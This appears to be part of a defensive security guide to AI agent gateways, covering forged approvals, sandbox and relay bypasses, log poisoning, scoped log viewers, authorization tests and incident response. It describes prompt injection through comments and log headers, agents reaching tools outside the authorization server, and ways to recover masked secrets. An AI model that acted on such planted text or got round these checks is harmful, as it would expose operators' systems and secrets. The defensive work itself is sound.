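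NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) describes a flaw in how Google's Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents, handled human approval. An attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge a confirmation and run an unauthorized tool. The library didn't check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched the original call, so it could have run a different command from the one a person approved.

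Vercel's flaw was in two packages that connect the coding agents Codex and OpenCode to tools on the host. The coding agent worked in a sandbox and sent its tool requests through a relay. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650*, the relay accepted a request from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper program. Malicious code in the sandbox, such as a library the agent had installed, could therefore look up secrets or deploy software without a request from the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes the same flaw in the OpenCode package.

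trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a blog post on the research behind these disclosures, found no public evidence of attacks. It lists the fixed versions as 1.0.29 for Vercel's Codex package, 1.0.28 for its OpenCode package, and 2.5.0 for Google's library. Administrators should check both Vercel packages, because NVD's entry for the Codex flaw gives the OpenCode package's name by mistake.

The three flaws required different kinds of access, but all let a tool run without proof that the model had requested that exact call. Vercel's repair is a good example for other products. Its relay now accepts a request only if the tool's name and input match a call that the software observed the model make. Each authorization is short-lived and works only once. The approval step requires the same match, so nobody can change the arguments after a person approves them.

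Such a check proves only where the call came from. A model misled by the stranger's comment makes a tool call that passes the check, so the gateway must also check that the run is authorized to make that call. Running a tool without a model is not always a flaw. OpenClaw's `tools.invoke` does so openly, as a separate method with its own required scope and tool policy. In the AWS case, by contrast, permission to send the agent a message silently included permission to run any of its tools with arguments of the caller's choice.

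AWS's fix covers only the managed service. According to trackr.live, Strands, the open-source library underneath it, still trusts the message history, so developers who use it directly have to reject tool calls in messages from callers. Rejecting the whole request is safer than deleting the tool call, because the previous message may also contain a tool call and would then become the last message.

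### Following information through a run

When a misled agent acts with the developer's own authority, a control has to check where the agent's information came from as well as who started the run. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system built for this purpose. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply regardless of what an individual agent decides.

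Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly than usual, as any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfill a user's request, even if the user had permission to perform it. For example, an agent that merged code without being asked would be escalating, even if the developer using it is allowed to merge code. Software usually can't work out in advance which actions a request needs, so SEAgent instead enforces rules about how information moves.

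During each request, SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. Before a tool B runs, SEAgent looks for a path to it from any earlier tool A. One of its rules refuses B if all of these conditions hold:

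- A returns unfiltered content from an external source.
- B writes or executes something.
- B's sensitivity is moderate or high.

If the developer's agent fetched the stranger's comment and then tried to merge the change, this rule would block the merge. It would also block the agent from passing the request through another agent, because the path can include any number of agents. But the rule applies equally to a misled agent and one that is doing as the developer asked. If posting a comment also counted as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block every review from posting its findings. To avoid this, the company would have to label commenting as low sensitivity or write a narrower rule.

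SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases, but not the message that starts a run. If the webhook put the stranger's comment directly into that message, the graph would show it as the user's own request, and the rule about external tools would not apply. The webhook should therefore pass on only the number of the proposed change, and the agent should fetch the comment with a tool labeled as external and unfiltered.

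In tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.82% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defense that isolates tools from one another. None succeeded against SEAgent. The InjecAgent benchmark included attacks hidden in a database that the agent searched. Of the attacks meant to cause physical harm, 80% succeeded against the unprotected agent and up to 54.55% against IsolateGPT, but none against SEAgent. Checking the rules took three to six milliseconds on average.

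These results depend on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people then checked. The researchers also wrote their rules for the kinds of attack they later tested. There is less evidence for systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues showed in a single case study that SEAgent would stop an untrusted search agent from getting another agent to unlock a door. Their larger multi-agent test measured speed and task success without labels or enforced rules, so it didn't measure how often the rules would block legitimate work.

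SEAgent may also reduce performance on ordinary tasks more than the paper suggests. To stop hostile text from lingering, it clears the agent's context after each request, then restores relevant entries together with the arrows that show where they came from. With this memory system on, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference, but on tasks that needed two tools it fell from 74.39% to 50%.

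By default, SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches. This makes it a list of forbidden patterns, like OpenClaw's old configuration guard, so a new kind of tool may get through until someone writes a rule for it. Some rules can also ask the user for a decision, and answering "Always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception. Anyone who later finds a way to trigger the same action can then use that exception.

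### Keeping decisions and credentials off the agent's host

Any control that runs on the same machine as the agent is at risk if the agent gains a shell there. Kodathala's aiAuthZ makes authorization decisions on a separate server for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent cannot read or change the policy.

Each user has a secret key and uses it to sign every message with an HMAC. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a nonce. The server verifies the signature and records the message as the session's active one. When the model later requests a tool, the agent's software must include the active message's identifier. The server uses that identifier to find the user, then checks whether the user's role allows the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the user has exceeded a rate limit. In the standard configuration, the server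 refuses any tool not listed in the policy.

The server can also hold the passwords and API keys for other services. The agent knows only a placeholder name for each secret, and the server inserts the real value after authorizing the call. An intruder who takes over the agent's host would find no long-lived keys there.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from a study of real agents, running each attack five times. A model failed if it attempted the dangerous call even once. Among the 14 models that completed all eight attacks, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With aiAuthZ in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since the policy denies the tool to the caller. The useful finding is that the protection was the same for every model, so a company could change models without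 weakening it.

In a comparison on nine case studies, the full system blocked all nine attacks. A version that checked only the arguments of tool calls blocked four and missed the five in which someone impersonated the owner and used a tool the owner needed. A version based on delegation tokens alone blocked none, although designers intend such tokens to work alongside a policy. Kodathala rebuilt these alternatives instead of running the original products, so the results are better evidence of each component's value than of how competing software performs.

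On AgentDojo's banking tasks, aiAuthZ blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and password changes. It used a list of approved payees because an identity check can't stop hostile text that acts through the genuine user's session. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. Both models had already resisted every attack without a defense, so on this test aiAuthZ reduced usefulness without lowering the attack success rate. On the same tasks, attacks succeeded against Ji and colleagues' unprotected agent 51.39% of the time. Because unprotected agents can differ this much, an administrator should test a defense with the model the company uses.

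The decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, not counting the network trip to the separate server, which will usually take longer.

aiAuthZ's main practical weakness is that it controls only the tools that go through it. In tests with two agent products, Kodathala left the products' own shell, file and web tools on, and the model used those instead without contacting the server. An administrator has to turn such tools off. Kodathala provides a program that searches the configuration for them, and a network setup in which the agent can reach only the authorization server. Moving the credentials is the strongest of these measures, because a tool that bypasses the server then has no keys to use.

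aiAuthZ and SEAgent address different failures. aiAuthZ would stop the intern from using the administrator's tools, but if the administrator may merge any change, it would not stop a comment from misleading the administrator's agent into merging one. SEAgent could block that merge because the agent had read outside text, but it doesn't verify who sent each message. Neither can recognize every series of permitted actions that adds up to something harmful.

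For the code-review webhook, the company could register the proxy with aiAuthZ as a system user, with its own key and a role limited to reading code and posting comments. The stranger's text would still arrive under that identity, so the protection would come from the few tools the role allows. The company can get most of this benefit immediately by moving the code-hosting service's credential off the agent's host and into a small program that can only post a comment on the change under review.

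### What a sandbox for each person leaves open

A sandbox limits the damage when a tool does something the other controls should have stopped. Giving each person a separate sandbox also keeps a misled agent from reaching a colleague's files. If the intern's role requires a sandbox, OpenClaw prevents the intern from getting around it by reading files on the host through a colleague's visible session.

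Restricting the agent's sandboxed file tools is not enough, because some parts of its software handle files without going through them. OSV's *GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc* (2026) reports that in sandboxed runs, the code that automatically loaded images into a prompt ignored an optional setting meant to confine file access to the workspace. The setting was off by default, so the flaw mattered most to administrators who had turned it on for extra protection.

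Tools that run on the host are another way out of the sandbox, as the Vercel relay showed. A sandbox may contain a malicious library but still let it deploy software through a host tool. Each host tool therefore needs its own check of the caller and the arguments. The safest choice for a sandbox that handles strangers' code is to offer no host tools that can access secrets or deploy software.

The sandbox also can't contain actions on other services. If the intern's agent has internet access and a token for the code-hosting service, it can delete a branch there without touching any files on the host. The administrator should block outgoing connections except to the services the agent needs, and limit the token's permissions as strictly as if there were no sandbox. If people share an account, an agent in one person's sandbox may be able to change another person's work.

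Finally, people and agents outside the sandbox use what comes out of it. The intern's agent might write a build script that the developer later runs on the host, or a report that the main agent reads with all its tools available. Logs can also carry hostile text out of the sandbox. The developer should review the script and run it first in another sandbox, and the main agent should treat the report as outside text even though a colleague's agent wrote it.

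## Giving a remote operator a limited view of the logs

Suppose an agent on the contractor's new gateway fails to download a library, and the contractor asks why. The reason is in that gateway's log, but sending the contractor the log file or a credential with general read scope would reveal far more than that. A scoped log viewer is an interface that returns only the records and fields a caller is entitled to see, without giving the caller access to the log files or a shell.

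### What a reader can do with a log

According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, gateway logs may contain tool summaries, errors and URLs, while session transcripts can contain pasted secrets, private messages, file contents and command output. Logs also contain session identifiers, which an attacker would have needed to exploit flaws such as the one that let callers reset an administrator's session.

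A working credential is usually the most dangerous thing to find in a log. Telegram puts a bot's secret token in the URL of each request, so an error message that includes the URL also exposes the token. According to OSV's *GHSA-chf7-jq6g-qrwv* (2026), OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.14 logged such messages without masking the token. Anyone who read one could impersonate the bot. The token could also spread through crash reports and support bundles, so deleting the log would not have been enough. The advisory recommends replacing any token that may have leaked.

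Suwansathit and colleagues say these tokens were logged at debug level, which OpenClaw doesn't record by default. The advisory mentions no such limit, so an administrator who kept the default level shouldn't assume the token was safe. VulnCheck's *Telegram Bot Token Exposure in Media Fetch Error Logs* describes how, even after the first fix, failed media downloads still put the token into error messages until version 2026.3.13.

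The first advisory gives its leak a severity score of 6.9 out of 10, which assumes the attacker is on the same machine. VulnCheck gives the second leak 8.7, which assumes an attacker anywhere on the network with no privileges. Neither score fits a gateway that offers its logs remotely, because the attacker can be on another machine but needs a credential with read scope.

PolicyLayer, which sells a proxy for controlling agents' tool calls, rates OpenClaw's log reader as low risk in *logs*, on the grounds that reading is passive and has no side effects. It recommends allowing log reads by default, though it acknowledges that logs may hold sensitive data. The rating reflects only what the call does to the gateway. Someone who has read the Telegram token can send messages as the bot without contacting the gateway again. The rating is still a sensible way to decide which calls need a person's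 approval, since approving every log query would be tedious.

Log access is low-risk when the records contain nothing private and nothing that works as a credential. OpenClaw's `diagnostics.stability` method comes close to meeting this standard. According to *Gateway protocol system and channel methods*, it returns event names, counts, sizes and session identifiers, but no chat text, tool output or tokens.

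### Choosing the records on the server

The viewer first has to authenticate the person, which rules out a shared secret. The server then selects the records that person is permitted to see. If it sent every record to the browser and relied on the web page to hide some, the contractor could read the hidden ones with the browser's developer tools.

In OpenClaw, general read scope includes diagnostic audit methods that named roles don't filter. If a role hides a colleague's sessions from an operator with that scope, the audit methods can still show traces of the colleague's work. The narrower `operator.sessions.read` scope doesn't include those methods. OpenClaw also rechecks access before it returns a file from a session, so an operator can't download a file just by knowing its identifier.

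The narrower scope can still reveal the more sensitive material, because a role that lets someone view other people's sessions gives them complete shared transcripts from every agent, including tool output. OpenClaw's *Gateway logging* explains that the gateway masks secrets in the logs it displays, but not in tool results or transcripts. If the developer's agent printed a file of passwords during a shared session, a colleague with session-reading scope could read them. The company should hide other people's sessions from anyone who doesn't need them. If some staff do need them, OpenClaw advises keeping sensitive work in draft sessions.

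A viewer built for the contractor needs broad read access to find the right log entries, so it could become another confused deputy. It should check each entry against the gateway's record of who created the session, regardless of the session identifier in the contractor's request.

### Removing secrets twice

A gateway should remove secrets from a record before writing it to disk, because backups and support bundles may copy the file. It can search each record for the exact secrets it holds and for patterns typical of secrets. Exact matching finds a token whatever its format, but misses encoded copies and any password the gateway does not hold. Pattern matching can find some of these, but only in formats that someone anticipated. A second search before display lets the gateway apply patterns that the administrator added after the record was written.

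OpenClaw now stores raw log records in files that only the gateway's account can read, and masks them only when it sends them to a remote reader, a console, a support bundle or an outside logging service. Earlier OpenClaw documentation describes masking before storage. Raw records preserve more evidence for an investigation, but any program running under the gateway's account can read them. If the developer's shell commands run under that account, the developer can open the raw log even if the viewer shows only masked records.

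Incorrect file permissions can also expose logs. GitLab's *GHSA-vr7j-g7jv-h5mp* (2026) reports that other users of the same machine could read the transcript files OpenClaw created, including any secrets in tool output.

When a pattern matches a value of 18 or more characters, OpenClaw leaves the first six and last four visible. This helps an administrator recognize which key an error concerns, but it leaves only eight characters of an 18-character secret hidden. If those are random letters and digits, there are 62⁸, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. If the secret signs webhooks, an attacker with a captured request could test every possibility offline in about two and a half days, at a billion guesses a second. A 32-character secret has 22 hidden characters, which is too many to guess this way. For readers other than the administrator, the viewer should mask the whole value.

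Administrators can set their own redaction patterns through `logging.redactPatterns`, but their list replaces OpenClaw's defaults. Remote log reading still uses the built-in credential patterns, and a few structural protections always apply. For other outputs, such as the console, an administrator who adds a pattern for customer numbers should also copy the defaults into the list.

Masking also fails if the same value appears somewhere the developers overlooked. GitLab's *GHSA-8372-7vhw-cm6q* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's method for reading the configuration masked secrets, but callers could bypass the masking through two alias fields, `sourceConfig` and `runtimeConfig`.

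### Returning named fields and accepting few questions

The viewer avoids that mistake if it builds each response from a short list of permitted fields. OpenClaw made a similar change to its `skills.status` method, which tells a caller whether a skill (an add-on for agents) has the settings it requires. According to OSV's *GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm* (2026), versions up to 2026.2.13 also returned the settings' values, so a client with only read scope could obtain a Discord bot token. Each check now returns only the setting's path and whether the requirement is satisfied, so the response has no field that could hold the token and doesn't rely on a masking pattern to recognize it.

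OpenClaw's records of completed webhook runs follow the same approach. They list the agent, job, hook and session but omit the model's successful output. OpenClaw limits each string to 500 characters and keeps it on a single line so that outside text can't insert what looks like a separate log entry. If the webhook's sender waits for the result and delivery fails, the sender receives the fixed value `delivery-failed` instead of the chat service's error message, which might contain a token.

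Named fields also keep a viewer's output stable when the log level changes. OpenClaw logs the text of WhatsApp messages at debug level, and an optional diagnostic setting adds prompts. An administrator who turns on debug logging to trace a fault therefore lets everyone with general read scope read private messages, but a viewer without a message-text field would not show them.

Requests need limits as well. A caller who can supply a file path may ask for the configuration file instead of the log. Free-text search can also expose secrets, less obviously, if it runs on raw records and masks only the results. Suppose the contractor sees an 18-character key of letters and digits with the first six characters visible and the next eight masked. The contractor can search for the first six followed by "a", then "b", until a record matches. Each hidden character takes at most 62 searches, so all eight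 take at most 496. A viewer should search only the text it is allowed to show, or offer a fixed choice of dates, severity levels and event types.

The `openclaw logs` command returns up to 200 lines and 250,000 bytes by default, but the caller can change both limits, so the viewer should impose its own maximum. The command's machine-readable output also includes the log file's name and size, which the contractor doesn't need.

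Finally, the viewer should record who made each request, when, with which filters, and how many records it returned. It shouldn't store the returned text, which would create another copy of whatever the log contained. OpenClaw's audit ledger won't provide this record. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol ledger RPCs* lists entries for agent runs, tool actions and messages, but none for reading logs. The ledger also holds at most 100,000 records from the last 30 days, so a gateway that produces more than about 3,300 a day loses records before they are 30 days old.

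### What a total gives away

Hiding individual records isn't enough if the displayed totals still include them. Suppose the company's intern can't see other people's sessions on the main gateway but can see its total AI costs. The intern's runs cost $9 this week and the total is $140, so the administrator and the developer spent $131 between them. If the administrator is on vacation, the developer probably spent nearly all of it. The intern could also compare daily totals and learn that someone ran agents heavily on Sunday night, perhaps to fix a security flaw the company hasn't announced.

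OpenClaw denies its gateway-wide `usage.cost` report to anyone whose role doesn't let them see other people's sessions. Its `sessions.usage` method checks access to each session before adding up the costs, so the total covers only sessions the caller may see. Rounding the gateway's total would protect less, because with three people, a caller could still infer a lot about one of them from a rough figure.

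The same leak can occur in a log viewer. A message such as "3 of 412 records shown" reveals how active everyone else was, as do gaps in a numbered list. The viewer should count only the permitted records and give them random reference codes.

### Separate logs or one owner

Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* describes separate logs for the gateway's decisions to allow or deny requests, for audits of access decisions, and for the agents' own output and errors. An entry about a tool call can name the MCP method, the tool and the server, so someone investigating a refused payment could learn which tool the agent tried to use without reading the agent's output. Viewing traces, which follow one request through several services, requires a separate role.

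Separate log names don't restrict access by themselves, because a reader who can query all the logs can query another name. The gateway's dashboard reads from a view called `_AllLogs`. Before giving someone access to the dashboard, an administrator should check what else that person could read through the view.

Sibyl, a server that offers tools to agents over MCP, has a simpler design. According to Sibyl's *MCP Tool*, only callers with the OWNER role, its equivalent of a super-administrator, can read the logs. They can filter by service and severity, and Sibyl returns at most 500 entries even if they ask for more. It accepts no file paths or free-text searches. But each entry has a `context` field that may hold anything a developer chose to log.

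Sibyl's fixed filters are worth copying, but its access rule wouldn't help the contractor, because the company would have to either refuse the request or hand over an owner's credential to explain one failed download. Google Cloud gives an administrator a better starting point because it already keeps the records that explain decisions separate from the agents' output.

### One record, three readers

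Suppose the contractor's gateway wrote this record, with an invented key:

`{"time":"14:07:22","level":"error","hostname":"agent-vm-2","agent_id":"ui","session_id":"s-318","message":"ui-kit download failed, status 403: packages.internal/ui-kit?key=pk7Qd2vW8sTn4RbYc3Zux9Lm, cache /srv/gateway/cache"}`

The contractor needs to know what failed and whom to ask. The developer, who manages the company's libraries, needs to know which key lacks permission. The administrator may need the machine's name and the cache's location.

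| Field | Administrator | Developer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:07:22 | 14:07:22 | 14:07:22 |
| Machine | `agent-vm-2` | Omitted | Omitted |
| Agent and session | `ui`, `s-318` | `ui`, `s-318` | "Your current session" |
| Event | Full message, with the key as `pk7Qd2…x9Lm` | `ui-kit` download refused, status 403 | `ui-kit` download refused |
| Key | As in the message | "Contractor's package key" | Omitted |
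| Cache path | `/srv/gateway/cache` | Omitted | Omitted |
| Reference | `R-K4T9` | `R-K4T9` | `R-K4T9` |

OpenClaw's scopes can't produce the last two columns, so the company would need a small program of its own. The program holds a read token for the contractor's gateway and runs where the contractor's sandbox can't reach it. After the contractor signs in through the trusted proxy, the program confirms that the contractor created session `s-318`, classifies the event as a failed download, and fills in a fixed sentence. The contractor can then give the reference to the developer, who adds the missing permission to the key without anyone sending a log file.

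Cutting unwanted parts out of the original message would be easier to build, but a reworded error could then reveal the key, as the media errors revealed the Telegram token after the first fix. If the program doesn't recognize an event, it should show "unrecognized error" and the reference. The contractor will have to ask for help more often until someone adds sentences for those events.

The contractor should receive no log records from sessions the administrator opened on the same gateway, because even an entry marked "hidden" would show that the administrator was working there.

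### When the reader is an agent

The administrator might ask an agent to find out why a gateway keeps dropping connections. The agent would read the log, which may contain text from strangers. Suwansathit and colleagues list a flaw of this kind, GHSA-c9gv, in which OpenClaw copied log headers word for word into the model's context. They argue that developers had treated such data as information and had not considered that someone could write it to look like an instruction.

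The closest published advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), concerns headers that a client sends when it opens a WebSocket. OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.13 logged some of these headers without cleaning or shortening them if the connection closed before the handshake finished. The client didn't have to authenticate. *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), by the Eye Security researchers who reported the flaw, describes getting almost 14,800 characters into the log this way.

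In Eye Security's test, the agent read the planted text while debugging, warned of a possible attack and took no harmful action. The researchers couldn't reliably make the model follow their instructions. This result is mildly reassuring, but they tested their own setup and didn't report a success rate for a known number of attempts. An attacker can also keep trying, since each failed connection could add new text to the log.

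*OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's advisory describes the impact as limited if nobody feeds the logs to a language model or other automation. That condition is hard to meet because users ask OpenClaw to debug itself, as Eye Security did. PolicyLayer describes log reading as a step that agents typically take before acting elsewhere, which is when planted text could do the most harm.

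OpenClaw has patched the header flaw, but text from outsiders can still enter the logs in other ways, such as through an error message from a website. Masking secrets doesn't remove planted text, because that text contains no secret. A length limit helps only a little, since an instruction can easily fit in 500 characters.

Log viewers should therefore show outside text to people but withhold it from agents. A person investigating a strange connection may need the exact header, which the viewer can display as plain text with links and formatting disabled. For the same record, an agent should receive the time, a fixed event name, a note such as "Origin header withheld, 14,800 characters", and a reference that lets a person open the original. The agent can still count the failures and work out when they began.

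The agent's credential should permit log reading and little else. Sibyl built its tool so that agents could debug the server, but the tool requires an owner's credential, so an agent misled by something in the `context` field would hold the most powerful role on the server. At the company, the run that reads the logs, like any run that reads outside text, should have no shell and no tool for changing the configuration. It should report its findings to the administrator. The administrator also has to keep the agent's file tools out of the log directory (`/tmp/openclaw/` by default), or the agent could open the raw records without using the viewer.

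## Testing the limits and responding when they fail

Every limit on the company's callers, runs and logs depends on code and settings that may be wrong. The administrator can find mistakes by attempting actions that each caller should not be able to take. These tests should run on a copy of the gateway with the same version and settings but invented data, because an attempt that succeeds may delete a session or merge code.

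### Every credential, action and route

The *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends listing each feature and the roles that may use it in a machine-readable file. One test per role then tries every feature. OWASP advises repeating the tests at every release, because most authorization problems arise when an update changes a feature and nobody checks the effect on permissions.

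An agent gateway often offers several ways to perform the same action, so the company also lists the routes. For its main gateway, it writes down:

- five credentials: the logins of the administrator, the developer and the intern, the wall screen's account, and the code-hosting service's signing secret
- twelve actions: read the logs, read a colleague's session, reset a colleague's session, run a shell command on the host, run a command on the build Mac, approve a shell command, change the configuration, change who may message the agent, approve a device, create a scheduled job, restart a build, and merge code
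- four routes: a direct method call, a chat command, an HTTP request, and a tool that an agent uses on the caller's behalf

Trying every combination takes 5 × 12 × 4 = 240 tests. The monitoring webhook and a caller with no credential, which OWASP's example also includes, would each add 48 more. Here is a sample of the tests.

| Credential | Action | Route | Expected result | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
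| Administrator | Change the configuration | Direct method | Allowed | New value in force |
| Developer | Change the configuration | Direct method | Refused | Configuration unchanged |
| Developer | Change who may message the agent | Chat command | Refused | Allowlist unchanged |
| Developer | Approve a shell command | Chat command | Refused | Command still waiting |
| Developer | Create a scheduled job | Agent's tool | Refused | No new job |
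| Intern | Reset the administrator's session | Chat command | Refused | Same history and identifier |
| Intern | Run a command on the build Mac | Agent's tool | Refused | Nothing ran on the Mac |
| Wall screen | Restart a build | HTTP request to the plugin | Refused | No new build |
| Code-hosting webhook | Run a shell command on the host | HTTP request naming the main agent | Refused | No new run |
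| Code-hosting webhook | Merge code | Agent's tool | Refused | Branch unchanged |

Direct method calls account for only 60 of the 240 cases. A tester who tried only those would have missed the OpenClaw flaw that let callers change the allowlist through a chat command. Suwansathit and colleagues describe another indirect route, which has since been closed. OpenClaw's `node.invoke` method relays commands to a paired machine, and one of those commands could rewrite the rules on which shell commands need approval. A tester who only tried to run an unapproved command would have been refused, even though the same caller could have changed the rules first.

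The wall screen's test can fail even on a fully patched gateway. When a logged-in caller opens a plugin page without a scope header, OpenClaw starts with write scope and lowers it if the caller's role allows less. If the company approved the screen's device for reading only but gave its account no read-only role, the plugin would receive write scope.

When an attack goes through an agent's tool, testers can overlook a missing check because a cautious model rarely attempts the forbidden call. If the model attempts it in one conversation out of ten, a test of ten conversations has a 35% chance of missing the flaw (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). OpenClaw works with many model providers, so the tester can connect the test copy to a small program that replaces the model and always requests the forbidden tool. The gateway should refuse every request.

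A refusal is weak evidence that a limit works if the credential had expired or the test program never sent it. Testers should therefore first confirm that each credential works, by the same route, for something it is allowed to do. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* tells operators to confirm both an allowed and a refused connection after every change to remote access. It also tells them to supply credentials explicitly when they test a remote address, because the command-line client may not use the ones in its local configuration.

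A server can return an error message and still carry out the request. AppSec Labs, a security consultancy, warns that some servers redirect the caller to a login page but make the change anyway. The tester therefore has to check directly whether the configuration, job list or branch has changed.

### When a passing test protects a flaw

The company should take the expected results from its own list of what each caller may do. A scanner can't write them, because it has no information about what each role is meant to do. If the tester instead recorded the gateway's current behavior as correct, every existing flaw would become an expected result.

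OpenClaw's old Telegram test required messages from listed usernames to get through. A developer who removed username matching would have seen the test fail and might have restored the flaw, believing they had broken a feature.

The shared webhook tests that Suwansathit and colleagues propose would carry the same risk on a larger scale, since one wrong expected result could require every adapter to have the flaw. Someone other than the adapter's author should review the expected results. The tester should also break a control on purpose, for example by giving the intern's test account administrator scope, and confirm that the tests then fail.

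### Webhook requests that must start nothing

For webhooks, the tester begins with a correctly signed request that the gateway accepts, and then changes one thing at a time.

| Request to refuse | How to make it | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | Remove the signature header | The code checks a signature only if it finds one |
| Wrong key | Sign with a different secret | The code never compares the signatures |
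| Altered body | Change one character after signing | The signature does not protect the text the agent receives |
| Old timestamp | Date the request ten minutes ago and sign it correctly | Captured requests never expire |
| Repeated identifier | Send an accepted request again | The gateway does not remember events |
| Any request while the secret is unset | Remove the secret, then send one unsigned request and one signed with an empty key | The check fails open |

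Requests with no signature and requests with a wrong one need separate tests. Jenkins' *Webhook signature checking is skipped if incoming webhook has no signature* reports that the GitHub plugin for Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software, accepted unsigned requests even when an administrator had set a secret. A test that only signed requests with a wrong key would have missed this. According to VulnCheck's *n8n*, the workflow tool n8n did not verify GitHub's signatures at all before versions 1.123.15 and 2.5.0.

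GitHub omits the signature header if its webhook settings contain no secret. If someone deletes the secret there by mistake, the company's gateway will receive genuine but unsigned events, which it should also refuse.

The request with the old timestamp must have a correct signature. If the tester changed the time but kept the original signature, the signature check would reject the request, and the test would pass even on a gateway that ignores timestamps. GitHub does not sign a timestamp, so for code reviews the tester should resend an accepted request with a new delivery identifier and confirm that no second review starts.

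For providers that follow Standard Webhooks, the tester should resend a message with the same identifier right away, again after restarting the proxy, and again the next day, because the proxy may have lost its record of the identifier by then. The later copies need new timestamps and signatures, as genuine retries have.

A receiver should usually answer a repeated event with a success code, so the tester has to check that no second run started. Checking for runs is also useful after an error code, because a receiver may queue an event before it refuses the request. The GitHub webhook receiver for Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, has a test that requires an error when headers are missing and requires the message queue to stay empty. The company's tester can put a different invented word in each forged request, wait for the queue to clear, and search the stored sessions and databases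 for those words.

### Authority that should have ended

To test revocation, the tester logs in with a test developer account, starts a long run, queues a message behind it, and leaves the connection open. An administrator then revokes the account's access. The connection should close and the queued message should never run, even after the administrator restores the account.

Removing a device, revoking its token and replacing its token each need their own test. OSV's *CVE-2026-34503* (2026) records that before version 2026.3.28, OpenClaw left connections open after an administrator removed a device or revoked a token. That release fixed both cases, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026), replacing a token still left connections open until version 2026.3.31.

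The administrator should also confirm that any role change took effect. If the gateway rejects an edited configuration, perhaps because of a typo, OpenClaw keeps applying the previous session permissions.

### How quickly attacks follow an advisory

Tests can't find every flaw, and the company may have only hours to react when someone publishes a new one. Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents on a visual canvas. On March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC, GitHub published an advisory for CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let strangers run code on a Langflow server by sending a single request. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attack on the security company's decoy servers at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later.

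No exploit code was public at the time, so the attackers probably worked from the advisory's description. Less than five hours after the first attempt, one of them was copying the environment variables, which on a typical Langflow server include database passwords and API keys. Attacks came from six IP addresses within 48 hours, but some shared code and servers, so there may have been as few as two operators. Sysdig set up the decoys only after the advisory came out, so it could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

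*CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) describes a faster case from Sysdig's decoys. An old server program in PraisonAI came with authentication turned off, so anyone who could reach it could list its agents or start their configured workflow. GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on May 11, 2026, and a scanner requested the list of agents 3 hours and 44 minutes later. The scanner did not start the workflow, so this was a search for vulnerable servers, perhaps in preparation for a later attack. The attackers may also have had more time than the interval suggests. GCVE shows a US government assessment dated May 8 that already noted proof-of-concept code, so some details may have been available three days before the advisory.

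According to Sysdig, organizations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, which is 24 times as long as the gap before the first recorded Langflow attack. Clark reports that even the latest PraisonAI package release at the time was vulnerable. A normal update schedule will therefore be too slow for some flaws that attackers can exploit without a credential. Someone needs to receive advisories at any hour and have permission to disconnect the affected product before a patch is ready. A flaw that requires a valid credential usually leaves more time, unless that credential may have leaked.

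A lack of suspicious log entries is weak evidence that nobody got in. Clark notes that in PraisonAI's own logs, successful requests without a credential looked the same as legitimate ones. A proxy in front of the server can record whether each request carried a credential, and an unexplained rise in the bill from the AI provider may reveal runs that nobody at the company started.

### The response, in order

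Suppose the company discovers that an intruder has been using the developer's access to the main gateway for two days. The administrator should work through five steps.

1. Cut off remote access. The administrator blocks the gateway's public and private routes at an outside firewall, then stops the gateway process. Blocking incoming connections is not enough, because the gateway fetches chat messages over outgoing connections and the intruder's runs may still be active. If the intruder could run commands on the host, the firewall should block outgoing traffic too.

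2. Preserve the logs before restarting the machine. OpenClaw keeps them under `/tmp/openclaw/` by default, and many systems empty `/tmp` when they restart. The administrator should also copy the session transcripts, configuration, pairing records and proxy logs to a place the gateway's account can't reach. The copies may contain secrets, so few people should have access to them.

3. Revoke tokens and close live connections. Stopping the gateway closes its own connections, but tokens for the code-hosting service, chat services and AI providers still work elsewhere, so the administrator must cancel them at each service. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* warns that a new gateway password may not take effect until a restart if it comes from an environment variable or if the authentication method has changed.

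4. Replace the webhook secrets, without a period in which the old ones still work. The new secrets should not go onto the affected host until it is clean, or the intruder may be able to read them as well.

5. Inspect everything the intruder could have changed, including paired devices, allowlists, scheduled jobs and the configuration.

OpenClaw's guide places replacing credentials immediately after containment, and examining the logs after that. Copying the logs before replacing the credentials normally takes only minutes and saves evidence that a restart could destroy. If copying them would take hours, the company should revoke the credentials first.

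### What a patch leaves in place

A patch replaces the OpenClaw gateway's program but keeps its database of approved devices and their scopes, because legitimate users need those records. If an intruder paired a laptop with administrator scope before the patch, the repaired gateway will correctly verify the laptop's signature, find its approval in the database and let it in.

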